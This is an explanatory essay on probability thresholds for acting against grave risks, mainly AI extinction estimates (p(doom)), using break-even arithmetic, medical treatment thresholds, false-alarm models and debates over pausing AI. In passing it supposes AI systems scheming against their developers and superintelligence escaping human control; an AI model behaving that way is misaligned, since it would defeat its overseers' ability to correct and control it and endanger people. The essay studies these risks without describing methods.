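# Probability thresholds for worrying about a risk, and whether action needs a precise estimate

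## The argument and its main terms

Some people argue that once the probability of a grave danger passes a rough threshold, a sensible person or government should respond urgently, and that a more exact estimate would not change this. The dispute is mostly about artificial intelligence. Some researchers put the chance that it will cause human extinction at 10% or more, while other people think nobody can estimate that chance. The same reasoning applies equally to a lump that might be cancer or an asteroid that might hit Earth.

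If an airline's engineers told passengers at the gate that their plane had a 5% chance of crashing, hardly anyone would board. Passengers would make the same choice at 4% or 7%, so the exact figure would matter only if the risk were much lower, close to the tiny risk that people accept whenever they fly. The *freak-out threshold* is an informal name for the rough level at which a risk becomes urgent.

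### Credence, expected loss and p(doom)

The engineers' 5% might come from a count showing that fifty of the last thousand flights by planes with this fault crashed. No such count exists for an event that has never happened. Someone who gives a probability for such an event is reporting a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, whether or not it is based on frequency data. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk in 1945 because it had some subjective probability given what people knew then.

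*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of a plane crash that would kill 200 people has an expected loss of 10 deaths. A 1% chance of an event that would kill eight billion people has an expected loss of 80 million. If the 1% turns out to be 2%, the expected loss doubles, but the best choice may well stay the same, because people usually choose between a few options, such as boarding the plane or not, rather than from a continuous range.

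*P(doom)* is the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases. Speakers otherwise mean quite different things by the term. The figures below come from *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 Axios news report, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

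| Speaker | Event | Time span | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | The next decade | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete | 20% |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete | 46% |
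| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | She herself dies from AI | Before 2100 | About 20% |

A headline could truthfully give Christiano's figure as either 20% or 46%. The Axios report lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while the book's website lists him at more than 50%.

The figures also differ in what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger, and this may be the most important difference for a decision. Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability given that people adopt some particular policy or fail to. Two people might both say 40% but have good reason to disagree about a strict international treaty, because one thinks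 it would lower the risk to 38% and the other thinks it would lower it to 2%. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction, though commenters replied that this question is also vague, because it doesn't specify whose policy or how low the risk must go for extinction to count as prevented.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

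1. There is a threshold of probability above which a sensible agent responds urgently to a risk this grave.
2. This risk is above that threshold.
3. No finer estimate would change that.
4. So the agent should respond now.

AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) gave an early version of the argument in *Post 45*. He wanted a simpler way to introduce people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He claimed that a chance of at least 1% that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, or at least 0.1% that a biological disaster does, is enough to justify working on those risks, without a theory about the value of future generations. His own figure for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty, but his argument didn't depend on it. This is the usual way to support premise 3. If even the lowest probability a person finds credible is above the threshold,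 it doesn't matter how far above it the true probability is.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes an "ultra-minimal" case for taking AI risk seriously. He argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, a weaker claim than a 1% chance of extinction. If one in ten such arrivals ended in extinction, a 1% chance of arrival would mean a 0.1% chance of extinction. A reader whose threshold for extinction risk is 1% could therefore accept Chappell's probabilities and still find the risk too small to meet that threshold.

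Chappell asks people who reject his conclusion to say which premise they reject. This is also a good question for critics of the four-step version, because each premise can be false while the others are true.

Elon Musk seems to reject premise 1, at least as a reason to stop. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that in 2024 he agreed with Hinton's 10–20% estimate, then said that the probable good outcome outweighs the bad one. On this view, even a high probability of disaster doesn't show that we should stop unless we also weigh the benefits. Others may want more certainty before they interfere with what people build. In *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, claims that many people in AI safety hold libertarian assumptions on which only near-certain harm would justify stopping a developer. A commenter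 who had worked with the same community did not recognize this description, and had more often heard that even a 1% or 5% chance is serious. I doubt that comparing impressions can settle who is right about the community. Elmore's underlying point holds either way. How much danger justifies interference is partly a question of values, so facts about AI alone cannot answer it.

Premise 2 receives the most criticism. In a comment on the forum post *AI Might Kill Everyone*, one reader guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. The commenter reasons that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade, and that the risk for humans is lower because they are more resilient and more widely spread than most mammals. If that is right, the risk is 100,000 times smaller than 1%. The weak point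 is the comparison with other mammals, since no earlier mammal built a technology of this kind, and the commenter says they are open to a much higher figure.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that there is a threshold for concern. They grant that a 10% chance over a few decades would make existential risk from AI a top priority for society. But they deny that anyone has an estimate justified well enough for policymakers to conclude that AI has crossed the threshold, and they offer no estimate of their own.

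Whether premise 3 holds depends on the response being considered. Elmore thinks 5% is more than enough reason to seek a pause, and that differences above that level mostly don't affect what to do. That may be true for someone who has already decided the losses from a pause would be small relative to the danger. Someone who thinks those losses would be very large might fund safety research at either 5% or 60%, but support a pause only at 60%. That person needs to know roughly which probability is right.

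The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. One critic who replied to Chappell argued that companies, universities and some governments already take AI risk seriously, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. The critic also disputed the probability, but these two objections would apply even if it were high. To answer them, a defender has to name a response that would lower the risk and show that more of it is worth having. Chappell deliberately leaves the form of the response open.

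### The common-sense policy test

Most of the support for premise 1 comes from analogy. To apply the *common-sense policy test*, one asks what a sensible person or government would do about a familiar risk of the same probability and severity, then treats the disputed risk the same way. Nanda says that even people who reject the formal theory of maximizing expected value will probably agree that bridges and planes need a chance of failure far below 0.1%. The test is attractive because it lets someone argue for a threshold from judgments that nearly everybody already makes, without first winning a dispute about decision theory.

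The result depends heavily on which familiar risk one picks for comparison. Passengers who refuse a dangerous flight can take the next one, so they lose an afternoon. But patients agree to operations with a 5% chance of death when the disease would otherwise kill them. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty will think of the operation, while those who think the world can comfortably wait will think of the flight. The probability is right in both comparisons, so the disagreement is about what people give up by waiting.

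Different time spans also complicate the comparison. A plane with a 5% chance of crashing on each flight, making two flights a day, would more likely than not crash within a week. A 5% chance of disaster spread over a century gives people much more time to learn and change course. Severity, however, makes the long-term risk more worrying, since a crash kills a few hundred people and extinction kills everyone. Careful use of the test requires adjusting for all these differences, which people who make the comparison in passing rarely do.

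### Three meanings of "freaking out"

"Freaking out" can mean feeling alarm, giving a risk priority, or backing a costly measure against it. The passenger in the plane example does all three: he is frightened, thinks about nothing else and refuses to board. With a risk like AI, people often do one without the others, and this causes much confusion when one person means the feeling and another means the measure.

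Alarm is a poor guide to credence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people who expect AI to improve greatly should already worry accordingly, without waiting to see the better systems up close, and he admits that his own worry has not followed this rule. Elmore, by contrast, says her p(doom) for the worst outcomes has risen from 20–40% in 2023 to something like 60% "by my feels", mainly because she has felt scared and powerless every day. She thinks this kind of freaking out harms the work. Nanda grants that someone can accept the argument without feeling moved to spend their life on it. In this report, the freak-out threshold concerns the response to a risk, regardless of how anyone feels.

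Giving a risk priority means putting attention, research and some money into it. Hundreds of researchers signed the Statement on AI Risk, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, and a person can sign it without favoring any particular law.

The page on the book's website describes even a 5% chance of killing everyone as far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI immediately. Nanda treats a 1% chance as grounds for choosing a career, and Chappell treats 1% as grounds for investigation and precaution. These responses differ enormously in how much people would have to give up, so there is no reason to expect one threshold to serve for all of them. Each response has its own *action threshold*, the probability above which making that response is better than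 not making it. None of these writers derives the figure. They rely on the reader finding it obviously high enough, which is more convincing for a career or a research program than for the closure of an industry.

### The argument in use

In *p(doom)* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he finds it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which literally everyone dies. He worries more about what he calls p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population. In one of his scenarios, criminals use AI to shut down the American power grid so they can profit from a falling stock market, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and a war follows.

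Marcus rejects the claim that nobody need act on such risks because nobody can estimate them. He says it confuses what people can know with what can happen. Nobody can precisely estimate the probability of a catastrophe from synthetic biology either, and he thinks it would be absurd to take no precautions for that reason. "But imprecision is not an excuse for inaction," he writes. He still wants a rough estimate, and quotes Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whose method begins by asking at what probabilities a decision would change. Marcus accepts some responses but rejects bombing data centers on the same evidence, because he does not think the risk is probable or imminent enough to warrant it.

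I think Marcus is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety. This removes a bad reason for rejecting premise 2, but it does not establish the premise. He says there is no solid argument that the risk is zero or even infinitesimal, but one could say the same of many imaginable disasters. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. To show that the risk is above the threshold, Marcus needs his scenarios to be credible enough to set a lower limit on it, and how far they do this is a matter of judgment.

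In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Other prominent figures had been giving similar odds for years, but millions of people were now hearing them for the first time.

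Axios explained the shock using the common-sense policy test, though it didn't use that name. It said almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. This analogy fits AI better than the flight with a 5% chance of crashing, because the dangerous machine does not exist yet and the sensible response is to hold off building it.

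Axios added that inside the labs, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Many people outside heard a safety warning. A defender of the threshold argument would say they heard correctly, because anyone who cannot honestly put the risk below 10% has reason to act, whether the figure comes from a crash record or from not knowing. A skeptic would reply that a number meaning "we don't know" should not be given the same authority as one based on a crash record. Many people set the argument aside and took Hubinger's post for a blunder, or for fear marketing before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

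Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was bringing his colleagues together for a briefing on the dangers of AI. A briefing takes so little time and effort that a 1% risk would be ample reason to hold one. The case for a ban also depends on how much harm the ban would do and whether it would work.

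## How an action threshold is calculated

A briefing is justified at a lower probability of disaster than a ban because it costs much less. The action threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much of the risk the measure would remove. Rough figures for all three are enough to calculate the threshold in a few lines of arithmetic.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability of the disaster and L the loss if it happens. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of pL. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk, so that a measure with f = 0.2 would cut a 10% risk to 8%. People who take the measure pay C whether or not the disaster was coming, and they still face the risk that remains. Their expected total cost is C + (1 − f)pL. They do better than people who do nothing when

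C + (1 − f)pL < pL.

Taking (1 − f)pL from both sides leaves C < fpL, so the measure has to cost less than the expected loss it prevents. Dividing by fL gives the action threshold:

p > C/(fL).

In the simplest case, a measure removes the whole risk, so f = 1 and the threshold is C/L. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of hearing a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack means a loss of 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If running worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%.

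C has to include both the money people spend on acting and everything else they give up, such as the cures that a delayed technology would have brought. C and L also have to be in the same unit, which for deaths means either counting in lives or deciding how much a government should pay to prevent a death. Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100 billion. Many people would pay more than that to remove the risk, so their threshold is lower than the one the formula gives.

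### When to treat a patient

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who has to decide on a treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. If the patient is sick, treatment brings a net benefit B. If the patient is healthy, it does harm H, for instance through side effects. The expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, and the benefit is larger when

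p > H/(H + B).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient with more than a 10% chance of having the disease. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. This fits what doctors do by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

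The treatment rule and the break-even rule are the same. Treating a healthy patient incurs the cost of treatment, so H = C. Treating a sick patient incurs the same cost but avoids a fraction f of the loss L, so B = fL − C. Then H + B = fL, so the treatment threshold H/(H + B) equals the break-even threshold C/(fL).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) applies the rule to patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to stay on a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding. In the trial it uses, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot within 6 to 12 months, compared with 1.3% of patients on the drug, so the drug removed about 81% of the risk. It also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Such a patient should take the drug if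 their chance of another clot without it is above 5.9%, as it was for the average patient in the trial.

Most patients, however, think a bleed is only about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. The trial results are the same for all these patients, but their thresholds differ by a factor of about twenty because they weigh bleeds against clots differently.

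Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe the easy mistake of counting a low probability twice. If p already stands for the chance of another clot, a doctor who also multiplies the loss by 7.1%, because only 7.1% of patients have another clot, gets an absurd threshold of 83%. Someone could make the same mistake about extinction by treating it as a smaller loss because it is unlikely, then multiplying that loss by its low probability.

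### Two measures against one risk

Take a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. A mild measure against it costs $10 billion and removes 20% of the risk. Its threshold is $10 billion divided by 20% of $10 trillion, which is 0.5%. A severe measure costs $1 trillion and removes 50% of the risk, so its threshold is $1 trillion divided by $5 trillion, which is 20%.

If the probability is 25%, the severe measure is better than doing nothing, because the probability is above the 20% threshold, but the mild measure is better still. The severe measure costs $990 billion more than the mild one and removes a further 30% of the risk. Dividing $990 billion by 30% of $10 trillion gives 33%, and below that probability the mild measure is better than the severe one. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, in billions of dollars.

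| Probability of the disaster | Do nothing | Mild measure | Severe measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 18 | 1,005 |
| 5% | 500 | 410 | 1,250 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 2,010 | 2,250 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3,210 | 3,000 |

At 25%, a government that compares the severe measure only with doing nothing will take it and end up $240 billion worse off on average than if it had taken the mild measure.

The threshold for the severe measure changes again if the government can take both measures, even though the disaster is the same. Suppose the severe measure halves whatever risk the mild one leaves. Adding it to the mild measure then removes a further 40% of the original risk for $1 trillion, so it is worth adding when the original risk is above 25%, rather than 33%.

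A threshold therefore applies to a particular action compared with its alternatives, not to a risk by itself. How probable this disaster must be before it deserves an urgent response depends on what the response is and what people would do instead. The first premise of the threshold argument, that a sensible agent responds urgently above some probability, is incomplete without both.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test to the doctor's options, which replaces the single treatment threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and orders the test first if it is between them, provided the information is worth the cost and risk of getting it.

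### False alarms and misses

A fire alarm has to distinguish fires from burnt toast, though both make smoke. A very sensitive alarm will catch almost every fire but will often wake people for nothing. Lowering its sensitivity reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a fire. No sensitivity setting eliminates both errors, because a small fire can make less smoke than a lot of burnt toast. A better sensor that can tell the two kinds of smoke apart can reduce both errors.

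The right setting depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed fire does a hundred times as much harm as evacuating the building, and evacuating prevents all of that harm, the alarm should sound whenever the smoke indicates at least a 1% chance of fire. Nesse uses this reasoning to explain panic attacks. He argues that natural selection produced a response that often goes off when there is no danger, because false alarms do little harm and missing a predator is fatal.

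He says that with a 1% threshold, 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises that just reach the threshold. Louder or closer noises are more likely to be a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate this share for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and forecasters warn whenever the probability is above 10%, then 45% of the warnings will be false alarms. If most forecasts are only just above 10%, the figure could approach 90%.

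Roulston and Smith take their title from Aesop's fable, in which villagers stop responding to a shepherd boy's warnings and a wolf then kills the flock. They suggest that people have judged the boy too harshly. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, at $10 an hour, whenever they run up the hill, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is the $60 of lost work divided by the $600 of lost sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%.

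In a retelling of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" that circulates online, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he shouts the same thing and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The villagers wrongly treated a quiet day as proof that the boy was wrong. If his estimate was right each time, there was a 90% chance that the first two days would pass without a wolf. Likewise, a doctor who treats everyone with a 10% chance of a deadly disease will mostly treat healthy people, and finding out afterwards that one of them was healthy does not make the decision a bad one.

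A long run of quiet days is much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose the villagers wonder whether the chance of a wolf when the boy shouts is 5% or only 0.1%. One quiet day is almost equally likely either way, so it is weak evidence. But the chance of sixty shouts without a wolf is about 5% if the boy's figure is right and about 94% if the true figure is 0.1%. After sixty such shouts, the villagers would have good reason to trust him less. The parable is therefore a reason not to blame a forecaster for the first few false alarms, but it doesn't excuse years of them. A quiet day also gives no one a reason to believe that 5% was correct.

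False alarms also teach people to ignore later warnings. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* reports that in a large project to install alarms in Cape Town homes, cooking smoke and steam set them off so often that people stopped paying attention and many households took them down. Roulston and Smith model this effect by assuming that fewer people respond when more of the warnings are false. In their simplest version, where precautions are cheap and forecasts are again spread evenly, the best policy is to warn only when the probability reaches about 58%, even though an individual who trusted the forecast should act at a far lower probability. Raising the warning threshold helps much less, with savings below 5%, when forecasters are rarely confident and the public is very impatient with false alarms. Roulston and Smith note that forecasters can avoid the problem by giving the probability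 itself and letting each listener apply their own threshold.

### What a 5% threshold for a pause assumes

Elmore called a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough reason to seek a pause, but she gave no figure for how much would be lost by pausing or how much a pause would reduce the risk. The break-even rule gives the combinations of these two amounts that would make her right.

The expected loss that a measure prevents is the drop in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A pause that cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, or from 70% to 69%, is therefore worth having if it causes a loss smaller than 1% of the loss from the disaster. The starting probability matters mainly because it limits how far the risk can fall. If the risk is 5%, a pause that made AI perfectly safe could justify a loss of at most 5% of the loss from the disaster, and a pause that removed a tenth of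 the risk could justify at most 0.5%.

So Elmore's claim assumes that a pause would lower the risk and that its cost is small compared with the loss it prevents. The second assumption is much easier to accept for extinction than for "catastrophe", which could mean something thousands of times less severe. She needs both assumptions even though she is talking about seeking a pause, which costs far less than the pause itself. If a campaign's only purpose is to bring about a pause, it does good only if the pause would, so its threshold cannot be lower than the pause's.

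Elmore defends the low threshold by comparing AI with food. She points out that most sandwiches made in dirty kitchens poison nobody, yet almost everyone accepts hygiene rules. Under the break-even rule, a small risk justifies hand washing because it is a small burden and works well. A pause on AI would be a much larger one, and its effect is much less certain. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a low probability can justify a rule, but not any particular rule about AI.

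*AI pause can be the best course of action*, a forum post from June 2024, argues that a five-year pause would clearly be good even if it only lowered the risk of disaster from 5% to 4%, although some people would die during those years whom faster progress could have saved. The writer puts the actual risk at 70%, but uses the lower figures to answer opponents who assume that only near-certain disaster could justify such an extreme measure.

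Counting lives gives a rough check on this. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people now alive, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million lives. By this measure, a five-year pause does more harm than good if the delay causes more than 80 million deaths, or 16 million a year, which is about a quarter of all deaths worldwide. People who expect AI to end most disease within a few years might think the delay would cause that many deaths, while people who expect slower medical progress would not. Anyone who also counts the future generations who would never live if humanity died out will accept far more deaths from the delay.

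The effect of a pause is at least as uncertain as its cost. If only some developers stop, others may overtake them, and the new leaders may care less about safety. Some critics also fear that progress would speed up after a temporary pause. *We're not ready*, an essay on pause proposals, says it is hard to tell whether various partial pauses would be good, because some could make AI's abilities grow even faster relative to protective measures. If a particular pause would raise the risk, no estimate of the risk, however high, can justify it. A higher starting estimate strengthens the case against that pause, because there is more risk to make worse.

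This may explain why Amodei and Musk, who both give figures well above 5%, also run companies that develop frontier models. They could believe, without contradicting those figures, that one company stopping alone would barely lower the risk. That would be a reason against stopping alone, but not against a pause that bound every company.

Another objection is that campaigning too early could discredit the idea of a pause. A commenter on the June 2024 post imagined a huge campaign to stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5, which was not yet out. The campaign fails and nothing terrible happens, then the same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous system arrives, people ridicule the idea of a pause. The commenter would not support a campaign yet, even at 5%, and would wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger.

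This is the villagers' problem again, and the campaigners' wording matters. If they say GPT-5 will probably kill everyone, people will stop listening after a few harmless releases. If they say each new generation carries a small chance of disaster, the public will expect most releases to go well. But waiting for stronger evidence is also risky, because a shepherd who loses some sheep can do better next year, while extinction allows no second attempt. The commenter's advice is sound only if clear signs of danger will appear early enough for people to act on them.

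### Probabilities that depend on what people do

It is unclear whether Elmore's 5% is the risk if nobody pauses AI or the overall risk, allowing for the chance that somebody does. Applying the break-even rule requires both the risk without a pause and the risk that would remain after one. This is why Yudkowsky's demand for a probability conditional on action matters in practice.

An ordinary p(doom) is an average over everything the speaker thinks people might do. Suppose someone believes the risk is 20% without a pause and 2% with one, and thinks there is a five-in-six chance that governments will pause. Her p(doom) is then 5%. A government that requires a risk of at least 10% to justify a pause might see that figure and decide against one. But her p(doom) is below 10% only because she expects governments to pause, and without a pause the risk is 20% by her estimates.

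Yudkowsky adds that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. As a partial fix, the person who reposted his thread in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests giving one figure for doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and another for doom all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence. The first figure might then be far too high as a forecast, and people would keep mistaking it for one.

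Another commenter thinks that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have a rough probability for it. They constantly think about the risk under particular conditions, such as AI systems scheming against their developers, or the leading company being responsible and having a three-year lead. The break-even rule requires pairs of figures like these. Someone with a figure for each of two policies can subtract one from the other to find how much lower the risk is under the better policy.

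### The minimum sufficient policy

Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky prefers to ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. Their answers show what they think the danger is. Someone who answers "a worldwide ban on training larger models" must think that the danger comes from large models and that no single country can deal with it, neither of which anyone could learn from a figure of 30%. Policies can also be easier to agree on than beliefs. One commenter described an argument about free speech that went nowhere until the commenter named the mechanisms they wanted on social media, after which the two sides quickly agreed.

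The main criticism of Yudkowsky's question is that it treats safety as all or nothing, although every policy leaves some probability of extinction. The commenter who raised this thinks people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. In the $10 trillion example, the mild measure is well worth taking at 5%, but nobody would name it in answer to the question because it leaves four-fifths of the risk.

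Others objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Several policies might be too weak alone but strong enough together, though a defender replied that a package of policies can count as one policy. If any of a dozen policies would work, none of them is necessary, so it would make more sense to ask for a minimal sufficient policy. Another critic saw no virtue in doing only the minimum to prevent extinction.

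One defender thought it was pedantic to complain about all-or-nothing claims. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door and is told it needs a new hinge, nobody objects that the hinge only has a certain probability of fixing it. The defender argued that talk of probabilities can distract people from finding out what is broken. A critic answered that fixing doors is much easier than predicting the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years, but they could have asked which policies best supported peace between the two countries, and how.

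Defenders also proposed standards for what counts as safe enough. One suggested a policy that would take preventing extinction from AI off the list of civilization's top priorities, and another suggested a risk no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but could not find the source. These limits differ enough that they would call for very different policies.

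Whether it makes sense to ask for the least that would work depends on how much partial measures reduce the risk. One commenter, who believes that superintelligence would certainly escape human control, argued that "either someone builds it or nobody builds it". If so, the question makes sense, because a halt with gaps has nearly all the drawbacks of a complete one and removes hardly any of the risk. But if each additional safeguard or year of research lowers the risk a little, a government that waits until it can agree on a sufficient policy will miss many cheaper measures that were already worth taking.

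## When a more precise probability would change nothing

A government can also lose time by waiting for a better estimate of the risk. Whether it should wait depends on how it would use the estimate. *Value of information* is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if uncertainty is reduced first. It is zero when the same action is best at every still plausible probability, because the government would do the same thing whatever a study found. Premise 3 of the threshold argument, that no finer estimate would change the response, is true exactly when this condition holds.

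In the example of the $10 trillion disaster, the same choice is best over a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the government can take the mild measure or the severe one, but not both. The mild measure is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 0.5%, and better than the severe measure if it is below 33%. A government that is sure the probability lies between those figures should take the mild measure, and a more precise estimate would not change that. The expected loss without any measure is $100 billion at 1% and $3 trillion at 30%, but the mild measure is the best choice in both cases.

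The government only has to compare the options at the lowest and highest probabilities in its range. Each option's expected total cost rises in a straight line with the probability, so an option that is best at both ends is also best everywhere in between.

People who defend premise 3 usually check only the lower end of the probability range. They argue, as Nanda did, that even the lowest credible probability is high enough to justify acting. This shows that some response is better than none, but not which response is best. A government that is sure the risk is at least 5%, and can't rule out 50%, knows that the mild measure is better than nothing, but it also needs an upper limit on the risk to tell whether the severe measure would be better still.

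### Englander's procedure

Aryeh Englander, the doctoral student whom Marcus quoted, turns this condition into a five-step method in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, which he first wrote as a comment on Marcus's essay.

1. Decide at which probabilities the decision would change.
2. Find a rough range of plausible probabilities.
3. Compare the range with the thresholds, and decide whether more analysis is worth the time and money.
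4. If it is, split the question into smaller ones that people can estimate separately.
5. Repeat the process for each smaller question.

Englander starts with decisions because he thinks most people in policy debates care about p(doom) only to decide how much to give up to reduce the risk. Someone with a very low figure might not support any AI restrictions for that purpose, while someone with an extremely high one might even consider bombing data centers. Someone who would make the same decisions at any p(doom) between 0.1 and 0.9, and is confident that the true figure is in that range, can stop at step 3.

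Englander offers 0.1 and 0.9 only as illustrative thresholds. He calls finding the right ones for a real decision a much more difficult question, and he was still working through the literature on it. This is a serious gap, because people who can't say which probabilities would change their decision can't tell whether their estimate is precise enough.

For step 2 he would combine expert judgments, models and other forecasts, giving more weight to sources with better track records. He leans towards spreading credence over a range of values for p(doom) instead of picking one. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's thread in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* similarly advises most people to give a range, because a figure is no use if it is more precise than the speaker's calibration can credibly support. For a choice that has to be made today, only the credibility-weighted average of the range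 matters. The spread matters for deciding whether to learn more before choosing.

The analysis becomes laborious at step 4. Carlsmith, for example, split the risk from AI into six questions and estimated each one. Splitting lets machine learning researchers answer the questions about machine learning and economists answer those about economics. But an analyst can get a badly wrong result by leaving out something important or combining the answers incorrectly. Englander worked on MTAIR, a project that maps the arguments about AI risk. Its first phase tried to break p(doom) down exhaustively, and the report was 147 pages long and still incomplete when the team published it. This is why he wants people to ask, before they begin, whether the analysis is worth doing, and to ask again about each part.

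The method can fail at step 2 without anyone noticing. If one person is sure that the risk is one in ten million and another is sure that it is 90%, at least one of them has drawn the range too narrowly, but both will conclude that further research is pointless and then do opposite things.

### Putting a price on a better estimate

When the plausible range crosses a threshold, we can calculate the value of information. Suppose the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of the $10 trillion disaster is 5%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The table gives the expected total cost of each measure in billions of dollars.

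| Probability of the disaster | Chance that this is the right figure | Mild measure | Severe measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 410 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 10% | 4,010 | 3,500 |

Without further research, the mild measure has an expected cost of $770 billion (0.9 × 410 + 0.1 × 4,010) and the severe measure $1,475 billion, so the government should choose the mild one. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would choose the mild measure if it was 5% and the severe measure if it was 50%. Its expected cost would then be $719 billion (0.9 × 410 + 0.1 × 3,500). The information is therefore worth $51 billion, five times the price of the mild measure.

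A quicker calculation gives the same answer. Learning the true probability changes the choice only if it is 50%, in which case the change saves $510 billion. A 10% chance of that saving is worth $51 billion.

The value of better information depends less on how uncertain the government is than on whether any of the possible probabilities is past the threshold. If the higher figure were 30% instead of 50%, the information would be worth nothing, even though the higher figure would still be six times the lower one. At 34%, just past the threshold, the information would be worth $3 billion. A government certain that the probability was 9.5%, the average in the original example, would also choose the mild measure but would have no reason to pay for research.

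The $51 billion is the most that any study could be worth, because it assumes the study is always right. A study that reports either "5%" or "50%" and is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing to the government, because it would keep the mild measure whichever answer it got. Since 5% is much more likely to begin with, most reports of "50%" would be wrong. The study would give that answer wrongly 18% of the time and rightly 8% of the time. After a report of "50%", the government should therefore put the probability of disaster at about 19%, which is still below the 33% needed to change its decision. A study that was right 95% of the time would be worth about $11 billion.

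Even valuable research may not be a reason to wait. If the government can start the mild measure now and switch to the severe one later without losing much, it should start the mild one while the study runs. Waiting would leave the whole risk in place until the study ends.

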